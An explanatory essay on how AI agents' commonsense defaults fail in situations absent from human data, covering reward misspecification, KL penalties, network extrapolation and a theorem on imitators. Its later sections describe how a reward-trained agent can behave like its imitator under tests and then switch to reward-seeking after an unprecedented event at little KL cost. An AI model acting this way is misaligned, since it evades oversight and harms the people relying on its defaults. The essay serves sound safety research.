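# Commonsense defaults in situations and action sequences absent from human data

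## What commonsense defaults are, and when human data covers a situation

A commonsense default is an unstated rule of conduct that an agent applies when neither its instructions nor its reward covers the matter. People rely on such rules constantly. Someone who sends a colleague out for coffee does not add that the colleague should pay for it, or should phone before spending a hundred dollars. AI agents, programs that pursue a task through many actions in a row, now receive similarly loose requests. Many run on language models, which developers first train on a vast body of human writing. A model acquires a learned prior from that writing, which is a set of expectations about what is normal or acceptable that are in place before it processes a particular case. Many of an agent's defaults come from this prior, since nobody could write them all down.

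But the writing records only what people have done, witnessed or imagined. An agent that works faster than people and in more places at once can end up in situations it doesn't cover. Do the defaults still give reliable guidance in those situations, and does training for high reward tend to lead agents into them? Answering either question requires some account of what it means for human data to cover a situation.

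### A reward that names one thing

The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If going straight through the vase is faster, and speed increases the reward at all, a robot that maximizes reward will break the vase, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage many other things in the building, such as electrical sockets and walls. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They also gave a reason to expect unplanned side effects to be bad on average, which is that the room may already reflect what people prefer, so disturbing it is more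 likely to make it worse than better.

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) makes the stronger claim that when a system optimizes a function of many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If a variable draws on the same limited resources as the reward, the system will run it down for as long as doing so increases the reward, whereas the vase breaks only because it happens to be in the way.

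*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the idea into theorems. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot optimizes a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants, that depends on only J of them. The rest are omitted variables, which the robot can affect but the proxy leaves out. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The first theorem holds that if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted variable is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and get a higher proxy reward, so the state would not be final.

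Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. Maximizing the proxy then gives about 7.1 to each of those two and nothing to the others, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which started from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, total value rose at first, levelled off and then dropped, so someone watching only the early results would have called the system a success.

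The loss in that arithmetic is modest because the floor is zero. The second theorem concerns lower floors. If no attribute can increase without limit while total utility stays above a fixed level, then for any level of utility, however bad, there is a floor low enough that full optimization ends at or below that level. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the robot optimizes all the way and that the proxy is its only connection to the person's values. Language models put the second assumption in doubt.

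### The reply from human data

An AI system can use evidence about people to infer a rule that nobody wrote down. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) placed a simulated robot in a room where a person, Alice, had already been moving around without breaking a vase. Their algorithm considered how Alice might have behaved under different preferences and found that the vase was much more likely to be intact if she wanted to avoid breaking it. The robot therefore went around the vase, although its instructions were only to reach a purple door.

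In the next test, the vase stood on the robot's path but far from any route Alice would sensibly take. Because she would never have come near it, the intact vase gave no evidence about whether she wanted it unbroken. The algorithm put a weight close to zero on breaking it, and the robot walked through the vase. Robots using cruder methods, which penalize any departure from the starting state or any loss of reachable states, left it intact. The failure depended on the robot knowing where Alice had started. When the robot didn't know this, the algorithm also considered routes on which vases break.

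Language models have read about many kinds of situations. The 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* used this fact to answer older worries that an AI would take requests too literally. Those worries were often illustrated with a story in which a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building and a genie throws her out of it. The essay observed that GPT-4 generally does what a person intends instead of what they literally typed, and that it can tell good outcomes from bad almost as well as an average human. The essay claimed only that the model can identify good outcomes when asked, not that it cares about them. It considered a solution adequate if it is "about as good as humans", and called any much higher standard unreasonable.

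That standard is enough for the coffee errand, and a current model probably does know about vases. But the standard requires a human judgment to match. Where no person has encountered a state or could follow a plan, "as good as humans" may not specify an answer, or may specify a poor one. The reply also concerns the judgments a model gives when asked, not what an agent does halfway through a task when the reward favors the shortcut.

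Models apply commonsense defaults inconsistently even in familiar situations. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, and a sensible helper would keep active projects and files with no backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. This result overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed in full.

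Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The questions were developed from ones that some model had already got wrong. Few of them concern conduct, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Still, the gap matters for interpreting experiments on unfamiliar situations. An agent that breaks a rule in a new situation might also have broken it one time in ten in a familiar one, so researchers need to test a familiar case too before they can attribute the failure to novelty.

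### Support and KL divergence

We need a few technical terms to describe where a model's behavior comes from and how far training has moved it. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of observations and actions on a task. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes imitation learning as fitting a policy to an expert's trajectories.

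A base model is an imitator of this sort: its only training has been to predict text, most of which people wrote. Reward training comes afterwards. The model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. The policy from which this process starts, usually the base model or a lightly tuned version of it, is the reference policy. Many training recipes subtract a penalty from the reward as the new policy drifts away from the reference, and the usual measure of drift is KL divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability of an action and the old one, then averages over the actions that the new policy takes:

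KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ new(a) · ln [ new(a) / reference(a) ]

Suppose the coffee robot's reference policy goes around the vase 99% of the time and smashes through it 1% of the time. A new policy that always goes around has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the reference policy, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is 1.6 nats for a policy that picks either route with equal chance, and 4.6 for one that always smashes the vase. If the reference policy had smashed the vase once in a million trips, the divergence for always smashing it would be 13.8 nats, and if it had never done so, the divergence would be infinite. A KL penalty therefore helps preserve an agent's defaults during training, because it penalizes making an action common more heavily the rarer that action was under the reference policy.

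The strength of this effect depends on the penalty weight, which is the amount of reward that offsets one nat. At the optimum of the penalized objective, the odds of smashing the vase equal the original odds multiplied by e raised to the extra reward divided by the penalty weight. If the shortcut earns extra reward worth twice the weight, the robot's 1% chance of smashing the vase becomes about 7%. If it earns ten times the weight, the robot smashes the vase on more than 99% of trips.

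The direction in which divergence is measured also matters. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy and the person being imitated can both have a small divergence from the imitator while the policy's divergence from the person is infinite. In the vase example, suppose a careful person never goes through the vase, but the imitator, unable to rule that out, gives it a 1% probability. The person's divergence from the imitator is then 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because 1% of the time it does something the person never does.

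The support of a policy is the set of outputs or action sequences to which it gives more than zero probability. This set is too broad to be useful for language models. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, the last computation in such a model, the softmax, gives every possible next token some positive probability, so every text is in the support. They therefore count only outputs above a probability cutoff and call these the "empirical support". This is a version of effective support, the set of outputs likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples. An output with a probability of one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples, and an algorithm that learns from the model's own samples cannot reinforce an output that never appears. Wu and colleagues also measured how effective support changes under RLVR, reinforcement learning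 in which a program checks whether the answer is right.

All of these quantities describe policies, but human data can fail to cover a situation even when the agent's next action is probable under every policy being considered.

### New states, new plans and new sequences

An agent may face a situation that no person has ever been in. For example, it might have access to every mailbox in a large company and be able to read them all in a minute. Human norms about other people's letters developed among people who opened one envelope at a time, and it is not obvious what those norms imply for this agent. By contrast, the cleaning robot described by Amodei and colleagues learns its habits in an office and then works on a factory floor. The factory is new to the robot, but many people have worked in factories, and a model that had learned from their experience could draw on it there.

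In other cases the state is ordinary, but no person could have come up with the plan. A search program might propose a schedule of ten thousand valve settings for a chemical plant that beats every schedule its engineers have written, for reasons none of them can reconstruct. The engineers know the plant and its valves, but they can't judge the schedule by following the reasoning behind it, which is largely how people judge a colleague's plan.

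A sequence can also be new when every action in it is familiar. For example, an agent tidying a firm's records might merge duplicate folders, close unused accounts, shorten retention periods and delete expired backups. Clerks have done each of these things many thousands of times. But doing them all over one weekend can leave the firm with no copy of a contract it needs, even though no single step broke a rule anyone had thought to make.

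The three can overlap, since a long enough sequence may end in a state nobody has been in. They are worth distinguishing because the remedies differ. A manager who saw the whole weekend's work on one page would probably spot the missing contract, but could study the valve schedule for a month without learning anything.

### Why literal novelty is too weak a test

Checking whether an exact sequence of actions appears in the data is not a useful test of coverage, because almost every long sequence is new. An agent with 50 options at each of 20 steps has 50^20 possible sequences, about 10^34. If ten billion people each completed one such sequence every second for ten thousand years, they would get through roughly one in three trillion. The test would flag nearly all harmless long sequences as uncovered, so it would not help an agent decide when to be careful.

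Effective support has the same problem at the level of exact wording, since any particular long text is extremely improbable. Wu and colleagues deal with this by counting all chains of reasoning that reach the same verified answer as one. Coverage also requires grouping sequences that agree in everything that affects how to act. An uncovered situation is then a state, plan or action sequence that differs from everything in the human data in a way that affects how one should act. If all the recorded vases were green, a blue vase is new but still covered. A vase that holds the only sample of a dangerous virus may look like any other on camera, but it is uncovered because the rule against breaking it now has a different weight and perhaps different exceptions.

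No neutral measure of distance can settle which situations count as alike. Amodei and colleagues ran into this problem when they considered penalizing an agent for changing its surroundings, because a spinning fan is either a constant feature of a room or a constant change, depending on how one describes the room. Cohen and colleagues make this dependence on description explicit by defining an event as any set of possible histories and calling it unprecedented if no history so far has fallen into that set. Every moment is unprecedented under some description. New cases keep appearing even under simple descriptions, as developers of self-driving cars have found with road conditions despite enormous datasets.

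Deciding which descriptions count takes judgment. A person would know that a vase's position in the room doesn't matter, but the algorithm of Shah and colleagues had no grounds for treating the far vase like the near one. A language model has much better grounds because its training data includes vases in all sorts of places. For the same reason, it may group situations too freely and treat the company's mailboxes as another stack of letters. An agent judges which differences matter using the same learned prior that supplies its defaults, so if its defaults are wrong for a situation, it may also mistake that situation for an ordinary one.

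## What a trained model falls back on when its data runs out

A neural network returns an output for any input in the right format. Given a picture of television static, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs still outputs probabilities for cat and dog that add up to one. Given a state unlike anything in its training data, an agent's policy still assigns a probability to each action. Unless someone has built in a way to decline, the agent will act, and something other than relevant data will determine what it does.

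Suppose a network is trained to predict tips from a few thousand restaurant bills of $10 to $200, on which people left about 20%. It is then given a bill for a $50,000 catering contract. If it falls back on the average tip in its data, it predicts perhaps $12, and if it extends the trend, it predicts $10,000. Both outputs look like tips, but neither draws on knowledge of catering contracts. Researchers have observed both fallbacks in real networks, as well as networks whose confidence increases as inputs get further from the training data.

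### The best answer without the input

As inputs become stranger, a network's outputs often drift toward a constant, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. That constant is usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

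f* = argmin over f of (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data, and L is the loss, the penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction. The inputs do not appear in the formula.

A cleaning robot's network might learn from people what to do about objects in its path. Suppose the right answer is to go around the object in 70% of the examples, push it aside in 20%, and drive over it in 10%, mostly rugs and cable covers. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A network that always gave each option one third would have an average loss of 1.10. If it always gave 98% to going around and 1% to each alternative, the average loss would be 1.40, because the loss is large whenever one of the alternatives is right. The lowest possible average loss for a constant answer is 0.80,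 which the network gets by repeating the frequencies in the data. If the robot reverts to this answer when it meets an object unlike any in its training, it gives a 10% probability to driving over it, whatever the object is.

Kang and colleagues tested for this drift on eight datasets. For example, they trained networks on photographs and tested them on sketches, or trained them on skin images from one country's patients and tested them on another's. To measure how strange the test data was, they trained a second, simpler model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant. The pattern held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models. The evidence for language is thin because only one dataset, a set of Amazon reviews,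 was text, and the researchers exaggerated its shift by keeping only the test reviews that the network had misclassified.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer multiplies the incoming signal by learned weights and adds a fixed number, the bias. After training, the weights respond strongly to the few patterns that matter in the training data. An unfamiliar input mostly lacks those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When they calculated what their networks would output with no signal at a late layer, the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

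The output does not always drift toward the constant. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger signals than normal ones and moved the output away from the constant. The output of a network that estimated age from faces also moved away from it when researchers added random specks to the pictures. The network guessed higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. Reversion is therefore weak protection against a person or a search process that picks inputs for their effect on the network.

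Kang and colleagues also used the drift to make a system cautious. Their network sorted images into ten equally common classes and could also abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. They trained the network to predict the reward for each option, and the system chose the option with the highest prediction. Guessing a class without seeing the image scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the better choice. As the researchers added noise to the images, the system abstained more often, although it had not been trained to recognize noise. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been the right label in its training.

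The same scoring would make the cleaning robot stop in front of strange objects, since going around has a blind value of −0.5 and every other action except stopping is worse. But if people had gone around 90% of the objects in the data, the blind value would be +0.5, and the robot would no longer stop. With these rewards, the robot stops only when that share is below 80%. A commonsense default that reverts to a constant is cautious only if caution would be the best policy for an agent that knew nothing about the particular case. Records of human work probably contain far more examples of people carrying on than of people stopping to ask. The penalty of 4 points also reflects ordinary accidents. If the strange object is the vase with the virus sample, the blind answer is still based on the harm a mistake usually does.

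### Continuing the last trend

Some networks continue whatever pattern they had reached at the edge of their training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with networks trained to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. The graph of a ReLU network, a common type, is made of straight segments joined together. The last segment has a slope of about 6, so beyond x = 3 the network continues along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 that gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 100 it would give 591 instead of 10,000. A network built from GELU units, which are common in transformers, also continued in nearly straight lines beyond both ends of the training range. One built from sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper limit, levelled off at around 20.

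Extrapolating in a straight line works very well if the true function is straight beyond the data. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on the absolute value of x extrapolates with almost no error. But nothing inside the training range distinguishes this success from the failure on x².

Whether a network continues the trend or settles on a constant depends partly on its architecture. Rocha and colleagues expect runaway outputs from networks whose outputs have no fixed range and that lack normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. A classifier's probabilities stay bounded because they must add up to one. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result for infinitely wide networks. A single normalization layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within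 a fixed bound, however far the input is from the data. Without one, the output grows without limit for some datasets. In the paper's small experiments, ordinary networks continued the local trend and normalized ones soon levelled off. A bounded output can still be inaccurate, and the proof doesn't show that it matches the average of the training data.

Rocha and colleagues argue that a constant is in some respects the more dangerous fallback, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an extreme one. An accountant would probably query the $10,000 tip but might not notice the $12 one. This is a good argument when somebody checks the output before it takes effect. It is much weaker for something like the robot arm that Ziomek and colleagues describe, which sets its motor voltages from camera images. If an unusually bright image produced an extreme voltage, the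 arm could do damage immediately.

A commonsense default that follows a trend would apply an ordinary rule more strongly the further a case lies outside the data. Suppose an agent learns from office records that older files are safer to delete. That may be true of files up to five years old, but an agent that followed the same trend in a company archive would delete the founding documents first.

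It can also be unclear which trend a network has learned. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied small transformers on a task they could solve either by counting symbols or by checking how the symbols nest. Both rules fit the training data, and the analysis covered only models that scored at least 99% on familiar examples, so tests on such examples could not have told the models apart. On new examples where the rules give different answers, 66 of 270 models applied the counting rule every time and scored zero, while about 10% of the models scored at least 90%. Similarly, "don't delete files that have no backup" and "don't delete files anyone has opened this month" might give the same answer on every example an agent has learned from, then different answers the first time it works in an archive.

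### Confidence away from the demonstrations

A trained policy can become less uncertain about its actions where its data is thin, even though more uncertainty there could make up for a poor fallback. Many robot policies express uncertainty by outputting a spread around an average action. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate expert demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a simulated hand. The predicted spread was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. Training had matched the spread to the expert's actions in the demonstrated states, but nothing had controlled it elsewhere.

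This seems to conflict with the 2023 results of Kang and colleagues, whose networks predicted a wider spread on more unusual images after training with a similar loss. The difference may come from the inputs, which were whole images in their study and 39 numbers per state in the door task. Neither paper isolates the cause, so it isn't safe to assume that a network's predicted uncertainty will grow on unfamiliar inputs.

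The collapse does the most harm when the imitator serves as the reference policy for reward training. The KL divergence between two policies with bell-shaped distributions and the same spread σ is the squared difference of their averages divided by 2σ². Suppose the reference policy turns a door handle by 10 degrees in some state, but the action that works is 20. Moving the average to 20 gives a KL divergence of 2 nats if the spread is 5 degrees, and 200 nats if it is half a degree. The gradient of the penalty, which pulls the new policy back toward the reference, also grows a hundredfold. Training therefore pulls the agent most strongly toward the reference policy's guess in states where no data supports that guess.

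To show that the spread caused the failures, Rudner and colleagues gave several reference policies the same average actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time, and varied only the spread. When the spread came from neural networks, including groups of networks meant to measure uncertainty better, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. When it came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, they succeeded almost every time. The neural versions all had a minimum spread, but it did not help. A minimum keeps the penalty from growing out of control, but the penalty also has to weaken where the reference policy has little data.

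Engineers can build in a fallback. In *Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model for Robotic Policy Imitation*, Pignat and Calinon (2019) controlled a robot arm with a Bayesian imitation policy whose uncertainty increases farther from the demonstrations, so that a second controller takes over there.

Rudner and colleagues' result shows a drawback of relying on a KL penalty to preserve an agent's commonsense defaults. The penalty is strongest where the reference policy is most certain, whether or not that certainty is justified. In the earlier example, an agent can read every mailbox in a company. If its reference policy gives 99.9% probability to reading on and 0.1% to stopping to ask, a new policy that always asks has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference. If the reference policy instead gave equal probability to ten actions, including asking, the divergence would be 2.3 nats.

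The numerical explosion probably doesn't occur in the same form in language models, since they choose among a fixed list of tokens and have no spread that can shrink to zero. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reward training for language models, describes a different failure, in which a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little increase in KL divergence if the reference policy already allows them. A very strong penalty slowed good and bad changes alike. The problem in both cases is that the penalty depends on the probability the reference policy assigns to an output, regardless of whether that probability is based on relevant experience.

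### From classifiers to language models

Transformers' predictions can also level off at fixed limits when the input falls outside their training data. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained small transformers to work out a polynomial from examples in the prompt and predict its next value. For straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, the average squared error was 0.000009. It rose to 0.04 when the researchers doubled the range of the coefficients and to 27 when they widened it tenfold, although ordinary regression solves all of these cases exactly. Naim and colleagues traced the limits on the predictions to the normalization layer before the output. Models trained without that layer no longer had these limits but still failed. These small models had learned only polynomials, so the result shows how the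 architecture can respond to unfamiliar input but doesn't establish what a large language model will do.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly. The researchers used Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and called a question unfamiliar if the model answered it badly before any further training. In one experiment, they trained the model on multiple-choice questions, arranging for the answers to unfamiliar questions to be half B and half C, while the answers to familiar ones were spread evenly over all four letters. The more unfamiliar a new question was, the closer the model came to a 50–50 split between B and C. The model therefore fell back on the best guess it could make without using the question's content, based on the answers to the unfamiliar training questions rather than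 the whole training set.

Developers can choose this fallback through the labels and rewards they use in training. When the researchers labelled the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Using the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity had no such effect. In reward training, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options averaged −1.75 points. The model guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points and abstained when doing so lost no points.

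The finding extends to reward models, which are networks that score another model's outputs during training. If all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data were correct answers, it gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general. This is a bad default for scoring conduct, because an agent trained on those scores could be rewarded for actions that the reward model has no data on. In longer writing tasks, scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low, and using reward models trained to avoid overestimates produced more factual text.

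These models lacked facts, but an agent in a situation its training data doesn't cover may know all the relevant facts and lack only a rule for acting on them. It isn't clear that this kind of gap registers as unfamiliar in the same way. The agent may also fall back on what it learned before its last round of training, as Anthropic found when Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining.

More capable models can produce more convincing fallbacks. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to list 25 comics drawn by a nonexistent artist. Small models in the Pythia family mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more titles. Invented answers made up about 15% of the output from models below one billion parameters and over 30% from the larger models. None abstained, but the prompts pushed them to fill a list and they had not been trained to decline,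 so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the change from repetition to invention supports the worry about plausible fallbacks, because readers can spot a repeated title at a glance but have to look up an invented one.

### Agents whose assumptions fail

Unlike a classifier, an agent acts over many steps, so it can discover that something is wrong and change course. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. The researchers took computer tasks that an agent had solved through typed commands, found an unstated assumption behind the solution, and broke it. For example, if the agent assumed it could write to a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only. The instructions stayed the same and the task remained solvable. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1%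 to 53.4%. Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers kept only changes that defeated the original solution. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) also reported a sharp fall in performance in environments unlike the agents' pretraining data.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of attempts, according to a language model that labelled each step. But GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry what had just failed. This behavior somewhat resembles trend continuation, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same. When the researchers described the change in the instructions, the models recovered about 72% of the lost performance on average. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what had changed and what followed from it.

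Ordinary reward training helped much more on the original tasks than on the altered ones. In Qwen3-8B, a small model, it raised success from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones. Replacing half of the training tasks with altered ones raised success on new altered tasks to 27.6%, with almost no loss on the originals. As with the unfamiliar trivia questions, training on cases where the usual answer fails changed what the model did in new cases of that kind.

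These tests measure competence in situations that people know well, since any system administrator has seen a read-only folder. They don't test whether the model checks that it should remove an obstacle before doing so, which matters most for commonsense defaults. Singh and colleagues give restoring write access to the folder as an example of successful adaptation, but in a real company somebody may have locked that folder on purpose, and a sensible employee would ask before unlocking it.

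## Why an imitator of people leaves room for reward-seeking in new situations

The door-opening agents failed because their reference policy was far too certain in states where it had no data. An imitator that stays uncertain in such states is the natural repair, but Cohen and colleagues found that it has a different weakness. It gives odd behavior some probability in a new situation, because a person might behave oddly there. Reward training can then make that behavior common while the agent stays close to the imitator in KL divergence. The researchers proved this for an ideal imitator and then looked for the same pattern in a language model.

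### An imitator as a weighted mixture

A Bayesian imitator works with a set of hypotheses about the person it imitates. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability to every action the person might take next, and each has a weight w(ν). Whenever the person acts, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The imitator's prediction for an action a is the weighted average:

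ξ(a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(a)

Suppose a robot's imitator starts with equal weight on two hypotheses about a person who carries boxes past a vase. Either the person never smashes the vase, or the person smashes it on 10% of trips. After the person has walked around the vase 20 times, the weight of the second hypothesis has dropped from 50% to 11%, and the imitator gives smashing the vase a probability of 1.1%. After 100 such trips, the probability of smashing it is below three in a million. It falls quickly here because the two hypotheses make different predictions about every trip.

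The imitator in the theorem has a much larger set of hypotheses, one for every computer program that can generate predictions. A program's starting weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves that weight. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical ideal of learning that no computer can run exactly.

The agent uses a learner of the same kind to predict the consequences of its actions, and it chooses actions to maximize a reward over a fixed number of steps. A KL budget limits how far it may depart from the imitator in total over those steps.

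### Twins that past data cannot separate

Suppose an imitator learns to handle email from records of office clerks. For any hypothesis that fits the records, such as that clerks open only mail addressed to their own department, we can write a twin program. The twin follows the original hypothesis until the agent gains access to more than a thousand mailboxes, and from then on it takes whatever actions earn the most reward. No clerk in the records had such access, so the twin and the original assign the same probability to every recorded action.

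In the theorem, access to a thousand mailboxes corresponds to an event E, which can be any condition that a program can check and that has never held before. The twin is longer than the original because it also has to describe E, the reward and the switch between the two modes. If this adds D bits, the twin's starting weight is at least 2^(−D) times the original's.

Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factors. The ratio of the weights when E happens is therefore the same as at the start, however long the records are.

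Every hypothesis has a twin of this sort, and the extra length is the same for all of them. Since the weights of all the hypotheses add up to 1, the weights of the twins add up to at least 2^(−D). After E the twins all follow the same reward-seeking policy, π. The imitator averages over its hypotheses, so for every sequence of actions after E:

ξ(actions) ≥ 2^(−D) · π(actions)

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio π(actions)/ξ(actions). The ratio never exceeds 2^D, so the divergence is at most D bits, or about 0.69 × D nats. This is Theorem 1: once an unprecedented event has happened, some policy gets as close as one likes to the maximum expected reward while diverging from the imitator by at most D bits. The bound covers all of the agent's remaining actions together, and a longer future raises it only by the few bits needed to write down a larger number of steps.

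If D is 30 bits, the twins hold about a billionth of the total weight, and an agent can switch to reward-seeking for the rest of its life with a penalty of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats. The 2024 wording of the theorem divides D by the logarithm of 2, but the proof supports multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, dividing gives 43 nats, a weaker but still valid bound.

### A cost that arises only once

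The total stays bounded because the imitator predicts each action from the whole history, including the agent's own recent actions. Suppose that after E the ordinary hypotheses give each reward-seeking action a probability of one half. Each of the agent's first few such actions then adds about one bit to the total, but it also doubles the weight of the twins relative to the ordinary hypotheses. After about 30 actions the two groups have equal weight, and soon afterwards the imitator predicts reward-seeking almost with certainty, so further reward-seeking adds almost nothing. Ten thousand such actions would add 10,000 bits without the twins, but only about 30 with them. If the ordinary hypotheses gave each action a probability of one in a thousand, the imitator would come to predict reward-seeking after three or four actions.

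Someone who simply ran the imitator would hardly ever see this, since the twins would take over about once in a billion tries, but reward training changes those odds. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive for whole outputs the same formula used in the earlier vase example, in which the odds of a behavior grow exponentially with its extra reward. Over a long sequence, the extra reward accumulates with each action, while the penalty for switching stays the same. If reward-seeking earns an extra hundredth of the penalty weight per action, the extra reward offsets a switching penalty of 21 nats after about 2,100 actions. For a task of 10,000 actions, the best policy is almost certain to switch.

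The agent can also wait before diverging from the imitator. Divergence over a lifetime is the sum of the divergences expected at each step, so a policy can copy the imitator exactly until E happens and still have its whole budget left. In tests under ordinary conditions, the agent would then behave just like the imitator.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, makes the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 on this distance would let an agent smash the vase on 1% of its trips even if the reference policy were a perfect copy of someone who never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize reward. Under a KL limit, anything impossible under the reference policy at least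 stays impossible for the agent, but almost nothing is impossible under an imitator that gives every program some probability.

### Why more data barely helps

More records of ordinary office work don't distinguish the mailbox twin from its original. Records of clerks who had a thousand mailboxes would, but other twins would remain, with switches tied to events that still hadn't happened. How much room these twins leave for reward-seeking depends on how simple the next new event is, because a simpler event takes fewer bits to describe, which makes D smaller.

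Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come rises as the history gets longer, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. It rises more slowly than even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof uses only events defined by the step number. "Step T has arrived" first becomes true at step T, and describing this event takes about as many bits as describing the number T. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Ten to the power of a hundred takes a few characters to write, while a typical number of that size takes over 300 bits. However long the agent has been running, some later step number has an unusually short description for its size.

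This concerns the very long run, and no agent will reach step 10^100. In practice, the worrying events are earlier, more ordinary ones that a short program could detect, such as the first time an account balance passes a billion dollars or the first message from a certain kind of machine. Proposition 2 doesn't establish how often those events occur.

A later paper, Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), helps with that question. It measures the novelty of a moment by the length of the shortest program that reads the history and stops at exactly that point. A program made of random bits also has some chance of stopping there. Along any one history these chances add up to less than 1, so fewer than a thousand moments can have a chance of one in a thousand or more. Novelties that a very short program can pick out are therefore rare, although the twin argument requires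 only one.

Ebtekar and Cohen also distinguish between short and long forecasts. An ideal learner that has never seen a certain kind of event typically becomes confident quite early that none will occur soon, but its confidence that none will ever occur can grow more slowly than any computable function. If the same holds for an imitator's beliefs about a person, data gives much better protection when an agent stops after a brief task than when it runs for years.

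### A language model as a teacher

In the experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with an imperfect reward and a strict KL budget. They first used the base version of Mixtral, an open-weight model, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained an agent to take over the teacher's side, with Mixtral as its reference policy. After each student's reply, a small separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (word fragments).

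The researchers couldn't find a setting of the usual fixed penalty per token that worked. If the penalty was weak, the reward far outweighed it once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, and if it was stronger, the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a network whose total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set budget, and slowly raised that budget from zero to either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, then dropped one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

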